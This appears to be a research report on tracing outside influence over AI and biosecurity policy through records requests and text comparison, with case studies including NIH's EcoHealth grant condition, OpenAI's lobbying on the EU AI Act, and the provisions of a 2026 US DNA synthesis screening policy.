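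Suppose a researcher wants to know why OSTP narrowed its definition of a sequence of concern in 2024, and obtains three documents (all invented here). A draft from 3 June contains the broad definition. An email from a DNA supplier on 10 June proposes a narrower one. A draft from 12 June contains the supplier's wording. This would be strong evidence that the supplier influenced the wording, but officials might already have agreed on 7 June to narrow the definition, without deciding how. An internal email from that week could show whether they had.

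Agencies often release documents as scans or PDFs, which can lose the editing history. American law lets requesters specify a format if the agency can readily produce it, so a researcher should ask for the original word-processor files and all attachments.

### Who has to answer in the United States

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 applies to federal agencies, including HHS, the Commerce Department and OSTP, but not to Congress, the courts, the president or staff whose only function is to advise the president. OSTP is covered because it has duties besides giving advice. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that its predecessor was covered for the same reason. The same court ruled in 1996 that the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy inside the White House, is not covered. A memo about DNA screening may therefore be open to request in OSTP's files but not in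 the Council's. An adviser who works for both bodies, as Jason Matheny did, can leave some records that are open to request and others that are not.

New bodies sometimes dispute that the law covers them. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the privacy group EPIC sued the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. The commission had failed to act on EPIC's requests throughout its first year. A court ordered it to open its records and meetings, and EPIC received outside groups' presentations to the commission. But the government withheld all 38 pages of Schmidt's financial disclosure.

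Two of the act's nine exemptions matter most for tracing influence. Exemption 5 lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, including most drafts and emails in which officials discuss what to do. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as a DNA supplier's customer list or false-alarm rate.

In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend exemption 5 to documents from outside parties who were pressing their own interests. An agency should therefore release a supplier's email proposing a definition, apart from any commercial secrets in it, but it can usually withhold an official's message to a colleague about that email. Courts often treat advice from a disinterested consultant as internal, so the agency might also withhold a contractor's paper on the same definition.

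When the released records include a supplier's proposal but not earlier internal drafts, they can make outsiders look more influential than they were. The researcher can see that the proposal matches the final text, but not whether officials had already written the same thing.

The Presidential Records Act of 1978 covers the papers of the president and the president's closest staff. The public can request them from the National Archives five years after the president leaves office, but a president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years. After that, the archives cannot withhold them under exemption 5, which protects deliberations, although a president or former president can still claim executive privilege. In agencies' files, exemption 5 protects deliberations for 25 years. The White House's copy of a 2023 draft could therefore become public in 2037,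 while an agency could withhold its own copy until 2048.

### Access in the EU and the UK

The EU's access regulation, number 1049/2001, covers documents that the Commission, the Council and the Parliament hold, including letters from companies. An institution has 15 working days to reply and can extend this by another 15. It can refuse if release would seriously undermine its decision-making or harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It can still withhold internal opinions on the decision-making ground after it has made the decision. The institution normally consults a company before releasing its letters, but the company cannot veto the release.

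These rules already allow requests about the proposed Biotech Act, which would make DNA screening compulsory. A researcher could ask the Commission for letters from suppliers and notes of its meetings with them while the law is still under negotiation.

In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives public bodies 20 working days to respond to a request. Section 35 exempts information about the formulation of government policy. A department does not have to show that release would cause harm, but it must still weigh the public interest for and against disclosure. The case for secrecy usually weakens once ministers have announced the policy. The government published its DNA screening guidance in October 2024, so withholding comments on the drafts would now be harder to justify.

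### Requests for three American texts

The table shows what a researcher could request for the 2023 executive order, the 2026 screening policy and the Senate screening bill.

| Text | Where to ask | What to ask for | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | OSTP, HHS, Commerce, Homeland Security | Outsiders' emails, calendars, drafts that the White House circulated | Now |
| Executive Order 14110 | National Archives | Drafts and emails of White House and National Security Council staff | 20 January 2030; some up to 2037 |
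| NSTM-6 | OSTP and the agencies that fund research | Recommendations, emails with suppliers, successive drafts | Now |
| NSTM-6 | National Archives | White House and National Security Council papers | 20 January 2034; some up to 2041 |
| S. 3741 | Commerce, HHS | Emails with Senate staff about the bill | Now |
| S. 3741 | Senate | No right of access; most committee files open after 20 years | About 2047 |

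The agencies' copies may be the only drafts of the 2023 order that researchers can obtain this decade. Agencies would probably withhold the text, but a partial release might still show when section 4.4(b), the clause on DNA screening, first appeared and who received it.

NSTM-6 is a more promising subject because an order had required OSTP to write the replacement framework. A good request would seek all emails, with attachments, between the responsible OSTP staff and a list of outside email domains. It would cover the period from 5 May 2025, when President Trump reopened the old framework, to 5 November 2026. The list should include suppliers, universities, AI companies and biosecurity organisations, because a request about one supplier could not show whether others had asked for the same thing.

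The Senate bill is the hardest of the three to trace through records requests. Senators' office papers belong to the senators, and nobody can demand them. For example, the RAND researcher Jeff Alstott wrote in April 2023 that he had shared a proposal for licensing AI with about 40 congressional staffers. No request to Congress could have produced that proposal. However, agencies often comment on draft bills, and their emails with Senate staff are agency records. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that exemption 5 did not protect such emails in a dispute about health legislation. State records laws can also help, because they usually cover emails that scientists at public universities send to Senate staff from their work accounts.

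### A grantee's stop rule

The best-documented example comes from biosecurity but does not involve AI. It concerns the conditions on one research grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The grantee was EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners including the Wuhan Institute of Virology.

In 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. On 28 May 2016, NIH told EcoHealth that some of its planned work with hybrid viruses appeared to fall under the pause. NIH asked EcoHealth for its own assessment and withheld the next year's funding.

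The group's president, Peter Daszak, replied in a letter dated 8 June that the pause should not apply. He also proposed that if a hybrid virus grew more than "1 log" (ten times) better than its parent strain, the team would stop its experiments with that virus and inform NIH. NIH accepted his argument on 7 July and made a very similar rule a condition of the grant.

The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) revealed the exchange. Its reporters saw notes that congressional staff took when NIH let them read printed copies of the emails, which had not been released under the Freedom of Information Act. White Coat Waste Project, a group that campaigns against animal experiments, later obtained Daszak's letter under the act.

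Daszak's text and NIH's share a run of six words, "show evidence of enhanced virus growth", or ten if software reads Daszak's ">1 log" as NIH's "greater than 1 log". NIH changed a promise about what "we will" do into an instruction about what "you must" do. The two texts came only 29 days apart, and NIH's earlier letter of 28 May had contained no stop rule. That letter is a dated record of the officials' position before the grantee acted, and such a record is missing for nearly every AI biosecurity text.

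NIH disputes that EcoHealth wrote its own oversight rule. A spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that similar language about a one-log benchmark predated NIH's assessment of this grant. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH and EcoHealth Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* notes that reviewers have used a one-log increase as a reason to look again at research. NIH and EcoHealth may therefore have taken the number from a common source, even if NIH took the sentence from Daszak.

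| Part of the decision | Evidence that EcoHealth influenced it |
|---|---|
| Wording of the stop rule | Very strong: close match, direct contact, clear sequence |
| Decision to include a stop rule | Strong: NIH's first letter had none, though officials might have added one anyway |
| One-log threshold | Moderate: Daszak proposed it, but NIH says it was already in use |
| Ruling that the pause did not apply | Moderate: NIH accepted his conclusion, but its own staff also reviewed the question |

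NIH's internal records could sharpen the last three judgements. An earlier grant with the same threshold would support NIH's account of where the number came from. The inspector general found the grant on the agenda of a staff meeting scheduled for 17 June 2016. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes a review by an internal committee. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that NIH let Daszak submit a corrected letter on 27 June after finding a factual error, so a researcher should compare that version with the final rule too.

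NIH redacted an important passage of the 8 June letter as commercial information. The passage answers a question about which research could continue if the pause did apply. EcoHealth's fallback plan would help show what might have happened if NIH had rejected its argument.

The records also corrected an official account of the rule's origin. In October 2021, NIH's principal deputy director had described the rule to Congress as an additional layer of oversight, which implied that NIH had devised it. The rule's wording also mattered later, because it referred only to "growth". When NIH concluded that one virus had exceeded the limit, Daszak replied that the experiment had measured copies of the viral genome rather than "viral titer", the amount of infectious virus.

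This case was unusually simple because one grantee negotiated with a few officials about a rule for its own project. For a policy like NSTM-6, dozens of organisations may have proposed similar terms to several agencies.

### OpenAI's paper to EU officials

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used EU access requests to trace OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act. TIME obtained documents from the European Commission, including official notes of two meetings and a seven-page paper that the company had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022.

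OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not be labeled "high risk" by default, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. It asked officials to drop an amendment that would have given that label to systems whose output could pass for authentic human work. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions, and permission to make safety updates without a lengthy official assessment.

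TIME compared the paper with the version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023. That version did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk, and it no longer contained the amendment. It also exempted some systems that only assist human decisions. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, concluded that OpenAI "got what they asked for". TIME does not report whether OpenAI got its request on safety updates, so it is unclear how many of the company's requests succeeded.

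The paper is excellent evidence of what OpenAI wanted, when it said so and to whom, but weak evidence of influence. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same approach. Two months after sending the paper, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which transformed the debate about general-purpose systems. OpenAI also said that policymakers had asked for its views. If so, some may have been seeking support for changes they already favoured.

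OpenAI sent the paper to the Commission and the Council, but TIME compared it with text that the Parliament approved. OpenAI may well have made the same case to members of the Parliament, but showing this would require separate evidence, such as the members' emails or successive versions of the amendment.

TIME called the Parliament's version the final text, but negotiations with the Council continued. The law the EU adopted in 2024 still has no blanket high-risk label for general-purpose systems and still exempts some uses that do not materially affect decisions. It also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most capable models. Whether OpenAI did well therefore depends on whether this outcome is compared with the high-risk label or with no regulation of its models.

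Biological risk hardly features in TIME's account. At a meeting in March 2023, OpenAI told Commission officials that it could adjust its models to refuse requests for information on creating dangerous substances. The note of the meeting records this reassurance but does not connect it to any provision.

### Who paid a White House adviser

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner used American records to investigate a person rather than a text. The records show that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, hired Benjamin Buchanan to help write AI policy. Buchanan came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Matheny had been the founding director. Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow staff from universities and non-profits.

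The article stresses CSET's funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. But the hiring documents show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits and that the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the documents are poor evidence that a donor paid for his government work.

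The records contain no evidence about who wrote any provision. The article's main policy example is the restriction on exporting advanced chips to China, which Buchanan helped design and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep. Anthropic's later support shows that it liked the policy but doesn't establish that the company brought it about. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

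Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every legal and ethical requirement and had taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. To test whether CSET or its donors influenced a provision through him, a researcher would need drafts showing his edits and his correspondence from that time with CSET and its donors. Any such records in White House files will stay closed until at least 2030.

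### The dispute over externally funded fellows

Some people who work on AI policy in government receive salaries from outside it. Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy helped to launch. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and other fellows worked in federal departments and congressional committees.

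Critics told Politico that this was a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had views on AI policy and financial or personal links to AI companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not draft legislation that could benefit their backers. Others worried that fellows would draw attention towards catastrophic risks and away from harms such as bias. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for full disclosure of where fellows came from.

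Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct fellows to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing or placing them. Both pointed out that other organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, fund similar fellowships. The Senate offices that answered Politico's questions mostly said senators made their own decisions or senior staff supervised the fellows. Supporters argue that Congress has too few technical experts of its own and would depend more on company lobbyists without the fellows.

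Winters cites reports that another funder, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, indirectly paid the salary of an OSTP official who later became the office's chief of staff.

Critics are right that a funder can gain access by paying a fellow's salary, and disclosure would help researchers as well as voters. But the salary does not establish that the funder influenced a provision. Suppose a fellow in a senator's office writes a 50-nucleotide screening window into a bill. If another staff member would have copied the same figure from OSTP's 2024 framework, the fellowship made no difference to the number. The fellowship might still have put screening on the office's agenda, if nobody else there would have worked on it.

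A researcher studying fellows in agencies can request each fellow's personnel agreement, job description and any ethics restrictions, then look for drafts the fellow edited.

### Redactions and delays

In NIH emails that Judicial Watch (2021) obtained, one official asks colleagues to confirm the exact nature of the agency's support for the Wuhan institute. A series of redactions follows, several under exemption 5, so readers can see the question but not the discussion that probably answered it. Congress can sometimes obtain more, as The Intercept's *House Republicans Release Text of Redacted Fauci Emails on Covid Origins* reported. Committees have their own powers to demand documents, but their members might publish only the passages that help their side.

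Responses often take much longer than the 20 working days that the statute sets. Tobias, in *NIH Grant Cancellation 6*, asked NIH for an answer within that limit. The Black Vault (2024) received a final response 44 working days after NIH logged its request. U.S. Right to Know (2025) published pages that NIH had produced in January 2025 under requests 55569 and 55612. Henry (2021), in *NIAID-funded Coronavirus Gain-of-function Research Data*, filed request 55702 on 7 January 2021. If NIH numbers its requests in order, the two lower-numbered requests were filed by that date, and U.S. Right to Know had waited about four years for those pages. A similar delay for NSTM-6 would last until late 2030, well after the policy takes full effect.

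### Who gets investigated

Requesters choose their targets, and many already suspect those targets of something. White Coat Waste Project opposes the kind of research EcoHealth did, and Senator Ted Cruz sought RAND's records because he believed RAND had shaped the 2023 order. These motives affect which relationships become visible, though they don't make the documents less authentic. After several years of requests about EcoHealth, the public knows far more about its emails with NIH than about those of grantees without such opponents. Other grantees may also have suggested their own conditions.

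Researchers can avoid uneven coverage by sending the same request about every relevant organisation, with the same dates and search terms. Many agencies release logs of the requests they have received, which can show whether most were about one group.

### When there is no record

People who expect their emails to become public may avoid writing them. Phone calls leave at most an entry in a log, and some messaging apps delete conversations automatically.

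Freedom-of-information law can cover private email accounts and text messages. In 2016 a US federal appeals court held that OSTP could not refuse to search for work emails merely because its director kept them in a private account. In 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have them. However, neither ruling makes deleted messages recoverable.

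A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that there was no contact. How weak depends on *r*, the probability that a contact would have left a record that the search would find and the agency would release. If there was no contact, an empty result is certain. If there was contact, its probability is 1 − *r*. An empty result therefore changes the odds of contact as follows:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − *r*)

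Suppose a researcher initially thinks contact is three times as likely as no contact, a probability of 75%. If the people involved usually telephone, *r* might be 0.4, and an empty search lowers the odds from 3 to 1.8, a probability of 64%. If they email about everything and the agency has searched thoroughly, *r* might be 0.9, and the odds fall to 0.3, or 23%. These values are illustrative, but a researcher can estimate *r* from people's habits.

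Congressional investigators also treated a missing email as evidence in a different dispute with EcoHealth. EcoHealth said that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to submit a report in 2019, and Daszak said that it had tried to tell NIH only by telephone. In a staff report, House Oversight Democrats found this hard to believe. EcoHealth had emailed the same grants officer about the report on 24 and 30 July, and Daszak had emailed an earlier report to officials as an attachment. Because EcoHealth would normally have sent an email, the lack of one counted against Daszak's account. NIH's technical investigation also found no sign of a lockout or of a request for technical support.

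### Lobbying reports and visitor logs

Lobbying disclosures and visitor logs are easier to obtain than freedom-of-information records but much less detailed. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, registered lobbyists file quarterly reports that list their clients, the issues and bills they worked on, the approximate amount of money involved, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or say what they asked for.

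Much of the advice on biosecurity never appears in these reports. Think-tank staff and academics often spend too little time lobbying to have to register. The act also excludes some contacts, including written answers to an official's request for specific information. So if an official asked an expert for a definition, the expert could send one without anyone reporting it as lobbying.

Visitor logs record who came to a building, when, and usually whom they were meeting. The Biden White House published most of its logs voluntarily, but no law requires other presidents to do so. A federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that the public cannot request logs of visits to the president's staff but can request logs of visits to agencies within the White House complex. A researcher could therefore request the names of people who visited OSTP while it was writing NSTM-6, but the logs would miss video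 calls and meetings elsewhere. The European Commission publishes more, including the subject of senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. All these sources help trace a provision mainly by supplying names and dates for a more precise request.

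## Five provisions of the 2026 DNA screening policy

NSTM-6, the White House policy of 5 November 2026, is the strictest DNA screening rule the United States has had, and officials left almost no public record of how they wrote it. A researcher can still trace each provision's history by looking for the earliest official text that contains it, then for dated requests from outside government, and then for whatever was new in 2026. This method relies on comparing texts and on the order of events. No drafter is known to have given an interview about NSTM-6 like Dean Ball's about the AI Action Plan, and no agency is known to have released a draft, so researchers have to use public statements by advocates and critics instead.

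### What the policy requires

Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research, directly or through another recipient, will have to buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an "Adherent Supplier". According to NTI, a qualifying supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener (a sequence-checking tool or service) that NIST has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A recipient can lose its funding immediately for violations and become ineligible for up to five years.

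NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from a research-compliance training provider, adds that HHS and the Department of Agriculture will maintain a public list of Adherent Suppliers. 王方 reports that the rules will be phased in over 340 days.

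### Fifty nucleotides

The 50-nucleotide threshold was more than four years old when NSTM-6 came out. According to Epstein and colleagues, replies to HHS's 2020 request for information broadly favoured cutting the old 200-base-pair window to between 40 and 50. HHS's draft guidance of April 2022 covered orders of 50 bases or more, and of 20 or more if the customer wanted a large quantity. The 2023 guidance kept 50. OSTP's 2024 framework then scheduled a 50-nucleotide window for 13 October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. If President Trump had left that framework in place, the window would have taken effect 23 days before NSTM-6 appeared.

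RAND's Jeff Alstott suggested 50 base pairs to the Senate in September 2023, almost 17 months after the HHS draft, so the number cannot have come from his testimony.

The people who replied to HHS in 2020 are much more likely sources of the 50-nucleotide screening window. HHS's window was 200 nucleotides, they asked for 40 to 50, and HHS proposed 50 after reading their comments. But so many of them wanted roughly the same length that the credit belongs to them jointly, and HHS's own scientists may have been moving toward a shorter window anyway. The replies are public, so a researcher could check whether any of them gave a technical reason for 50 that HHS later repeated.

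The same number can also measure different things in different policies. In the 2024 framework, 50 nucleotides is the screening window, which applies to dangerous stretches inside an order. NTI and CITI Program both describe the 50 in NSTM-6 as the minimum length of an order that suppliers must screen. An order of 3,000 nucleotides would meet that minimum, but software with a 200-nucleotide window could still miss a dangerous stretch of 60 inside it. A study of who influenced "the 50" should therefore treat the two as separate provisions.

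Some specialists wanted a lower length threshold. Kevin Esvelt told *Science* that an attacker could order many short fragments from different suppliers and join them together. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio describe new techniques for assembling genomes from short pieces, and want suppliers to screen "ever shorter sequence fragments". HHS had partly done this in 2022 with its 20-base rule for large quantities, but Epstein and colleagues list only the 50-base threshold in their summary of the final guidance. The comments HHS received between those two versions are the best place to look for evidence that an outsider changed a length threshold.

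### Eight years of records

On record-keeping, NSTM-6 departs from the framework it replaced. Epstein and colleagues give the earlier periods.

| Date | Text | How long suppliers keep records |
|---|---|---|
| November 2009 | Protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) | 8 years |
| October 2010 | HHS guidance | 8 years |
| October 2023 | HHS guidance | 3 years, or up to 8 if possible |
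| September 2024 | IGSC protocol, version 3.0 | At least 8 years |
| September 2024 | OSTP framework | At least 3 years |
| November 2026 | NSTM-6 | At least 8 years |

The suppliers' consortium published the eight-year figure almost a year before HHS did, and HHS wrote that it had developed its guidance in the context of existing industry protocols. That makes industry influence on the 2010 text plausible. However, HHS also justified the figure by noting that prosecutors have eight years to bring charges under the law against possessing biological agents without a peaceful justification. The suppliers may have based their figure on the same law, which would make it a common source for both texts.

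None of this explains why officials went back to eight years in 2026. They may have returned to the 2010 reasoning, especially as NSTM-6 also has screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. They may also have copied what IGSC members were already doing, or acted on someone's request. The open letter of June 2026, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, called for suppliers to record orders and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat that had slipped through screening. It appeared five months before the policy and had recordkeeping in its title, but its passage on records doesn't specify a number of years, so it cannot explain why officials chose eight rather than five or ten.

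A draft of NSTM-6 that still had the three-year figure would help more than any of this, because it would narrow down when the change happened.

### Machines that print DNA

George Church's 2004 proposal called for licensing the instruments and reagents that make DNA. HHS first covered the manufacturers of these machines in its 2022 draft guidance. Many commenters supported this, but several pointed out that manufacturers would need to track each machine throughout its life and that the draft didn't explain how. According to Epstein and colleagues, the final 2023 guidance told manufacturers how to check customers, track use, build screening into the machine and log what it made.

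This is one of the better-supported examples of outside influence in the history of screening policy. Commenters identified a specific gap in a published draft, and HHS filled it in the next version. HHS might have planned to add the material anyway. A researcher would also need to read the comments to see whether they proposed the remedies.

The 2024 framework made the advice a condition of federal funding. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the HHS preparedness office, confirms that federally funded buyers had to get both their DNA and their machines from suppliers that followed the framework. NSTM-6 added the requirement that the machines refuse unauthorised jobs. There is no known dated request for that exact rule. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* argued after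 the May 2025 order that existing rules did not deal adequately with the machines, but such a general complaint could have led to many different rules. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers. If so, the refusal rule probably did not come from a long campaign, although a single well-timed email could have prompted it.

Gigi Gronvall objected that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for machines already in laboratories but does not require them to. Leaving out older machines suits manufacturers and universities, which would otherwise have to replace or modify equipment. It would also suit an official who saw no practical way to find them all.

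### From attestation to verification

NSTM-6 has NIST verify screeners instead of relying on self-attestations. Eurofins Genomics, for example, states on its web page *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance* that it follows the 2024 framework.

Executive Order 14110 had already asked NIST to work out how to assess whether screening met a standard and told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither agency had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The next month, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium published *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), which resulted from its work with NIST on how to verify compliance and included a draft NIST guide for suppliers.

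In June 2025 Mackelprang, writing for the same consortium, recommended requiring screening to pass a third-party test. On 9 July ARI criticised self-attestation, and on 23 July the AI Action Plan rejected it. The consortium and ARI both made their requests more than a year before NSTM-6, early enough to have influenced it. But officials had wanted "verifiable" screening since 2023 and had already assigned NIST much of the preparatory work.

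The choice of NIST as the tester is more informative than the decision to test. The consortium's wording would have allowed a private laboratory to run the tests, and the 2023 order had given the stress tests to a different department. NIST was an obvious choice because it already ran a programme called *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* and had spent several years developing benchmarks for screening tools. The consortium helped with some of that work, which makes it the strongest outside candidate for having influenced this provision, but also makes it less clearly an outsider. If NIST staff and the consortium developed an idea together, it may be unclear which influenced the other.

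### Penalties

The source of the penalties is the easiest to establish. Executive Order 14292, of May 2025, told OSTP to include the order's enforcement terms in the new framework. *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also interprets the order as an instruction to add enforcement. The order makes compliance relevant to payment under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. It lets one researcher's violation count against the whole institution and allows immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. NTI finds that NSTM-6 includes all of these terms and the order's requirement for a review at least every four years.

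The June and July 2025 requests from the consortium and ARI cannot have caused these terms, because the order came first. Johns Hopkins wrote to the administration in March, before the order, but did not ask for new penalties.

Someone outside government may still have influenced the May order. Its enforcement terms apply to the whole order, which is mostly about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which deals with those experiments, also relies on federal funding prohibitions. The DNA screening penalties may therefore owe more to critics of pathogen research than to anyone who campaigned on DNA synthesis. A researcher would have to trace the order to find out.

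### The verdicts

The table gives two verdicts for each provision, one on which official text it came from and one on outside influence. "Documented" means an official record states the connection. "Probable" means the dates and content favour the explanation over the rivals considered here. "Possible" means at least one rival fits about as well. "Unknown" means either that no dated request matches the provision closely enough or that the evidence doesn't distinguish between the candidates.

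| Provision | Earliest official text found | 2024 framework | Official source | Outside influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-nucleotide threshold | HHS draft, April 2022 | 50-nucleotide window, due October 2026 | Probable: HHS guidance and the 2024 framework | Probable for the 2020 commenters jointly; unknown for any one group |
| Records for eight years | HHS guidance, October 2010 | Three years | Possible: the 2010 guidance | Possible for the IGSC; unknown who prompted the return to eight |
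| Benchtop machines with built-in screening | HHS guidance, October 2023 | Covers purchases of machines | Probable: the 2023 guidance | Probable for commenters on the 2022 draft jointly |
| Machines that refuse unauthorised jobs | NSTM-6 | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Screeners verified by NIST | Executive Order 14110 began the preparatory work | Self-attestation | Probable: both orders and the Action Plan | Possible for the consortium and ARI |
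| Penalties | Executive Order 14292 | Funding condition without these penalties | Documented | Unknown |

The only "documented" verdict is for the influence of an order rather than a stakeholder. Both "probable" verdicts on outside influence trace back to HHS consultations on voluntary guidance, for which the agency published the comments. For the parts that were new in 2026, no verdict on outside influence is stronger than "possible".

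### Why agreement defeats attribution

By mid-2026 support for mandatory screening was unusually broad. The signatories of the June open letter that GEN reported included DNA manufacturers, who would have to do the screening. Few organised groups were making the case, which Epstein and colleagues describe, that screening is largely performative because universities already oversee risky work.

Such agreement makes a policy more likely but makes it harder to credit any one supporter. Suppose six groups ask for the same provision, and each request independently has a 30% chance of being enough to persuade officials. If officials would not have acted unprompted, the chance that they adopt the provision is

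1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 0.88

A particular group makes the difference only if its own request would have been enough and the other five would not:

0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.05

If that group had asked alone, its chance of making the difference would have been 30%. With five allies, the chance of success rises from 30% to 88%, but each group's chance of having been necessary falls to 5%. These numbers are illustrative, but the same thing happens with any probability between 0 and 1. The rarity score used in text-reuse analysis leads to the same conclusion because it gives zero to a request that everyone makes.

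The groups also share arguments. Christine Wormuth, writing for NTI, describes the purchase of synthetic DNA as the point where "digital ideas become physical reality". *Competitive Compliance* (Franz, Hovde and Weathers, 2026) describes the aim of screening as stopping pathogens from "moving from digital design to physical reality". Even if NSTM-6 contained a similar phrase, that would not show that it came from either source, because Mehta and Hopkins point out that a federal advisory board was already focusing on the transition from digital to physical in 2006.

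### Authors, staff and funders in common

The calculation above assumes six independent groups, but the screening advocates are not independent. The June 2026 roadmap on the website of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is Sentinel Bio's own strategy. Counting it as a request from each organisation would count it twice. Scott Weathers co-wrote *Competitive Compliance*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, and is also named on ARI's July 2025 request. The article on "universal gene synthesis screening" appeared both on the institute's website and in the Washington Examiner, as the opinion piece *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

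Groups that make competing products also write together. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) has authors from RAND, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) and SecureDNA, and the last two both offer free screening software. IBBIS grew out of a 2020 proposal by NTI and the World Economic Forum. Tessa Alexanian, who built its software, joined Sentinel Bio on the day the White House released NSTM-6. Former officials add further links. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter section on screening. Its lead author was President Biden's homeland security adviser, and one contributor, Beth Cameron, had worked at both NTI and the White House.

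Funding also connects these organisations. Open Philanthropy has made grants to the Johns Hopkins centre, NTI's biosecurity programme, RAND and the Institute for Progress. Sentinel Bio is also a grant-maker. Shared funding means that four similar letters may reflect one decision about what to work on, though it does not prove that the funder dictated their requests.

A researcher can deal with this by treating organisations that share an author or draft as a single source for that request. This makes the coalition's influence easier to detect, because there are fewer rival sources to rule out, but the researcher can no longer divide credit among its members. The 2009 supplier protocol deserves more weight as an independent source, because it predates most of these organisations.

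### Where the groups disagree

If everyone wants screening, its adoption is very weak evidence of who was influential. Cases where one group wanted something that another did not are more useful, and the table lists six.

| Question | Competing answers | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers must screen? | All that sell in the United States (S. 3741, NTI, the open letter), or those serving federally funded buyers (2024 framework) | Those serving federally funded buyers |
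| Which research is covered? | All federally funded research involving DNA synthesis (ARI), or life sciences only (2024 framework) | Life sciences only |
| How short a sequence? | Shorter than 50 (Monrad and colleagues), or 50 (2024 framework) | 50 |
| Who tests the screening? | A third party (Mackelprang), Homeland Security (Executive Order 14110), or NIST | NIST |
| Should buyers see a list of compliant suppliers? | Yes (the Johns Hopkins website), or keep bad actors guessing (Monrad and colleagues) | Yes |
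| How often should officials review the rules? | Every two years (NTI, for rules under a new law), or at least every four (Executive Order 14292) | At least every four |

On four of the six questions, officials kept the answer from an earlier official text. ARI wanted wider coverage and Sentinel Bio wanted shorter sequences screened, but officials adopted neither proposal. This is evidence against the idea that specialists dictated the policy, although the same groups may have prevented a weaker one.

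Two weeks after ARI asked for broader coverage, the AI Action Plan extended the funding condition to all scientific research, but NSTM-6 limited it to life sciences again. Somebody may have objected in between, or officials may have decided that Executive Order 14292, which is about biological research, did not authorise them to go further. ARI also wanted the rule to cover entire institutions, including what they buy with other money. NTI and CITI Program describe a duty on funding recipients, which might have that effect, in which case ARI got more of what it asked for than the table shows.

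The row on supplier lists shows a conflict between allies. A public list of certified suppliers works against the "strategic ambiguity" that Sentinel Bio wants, because attackers could use it to avoid those suppliers. But honest buyers need the list to follow the rule, so officials would have had a good reason to include it even if nobody had lobbied for it.

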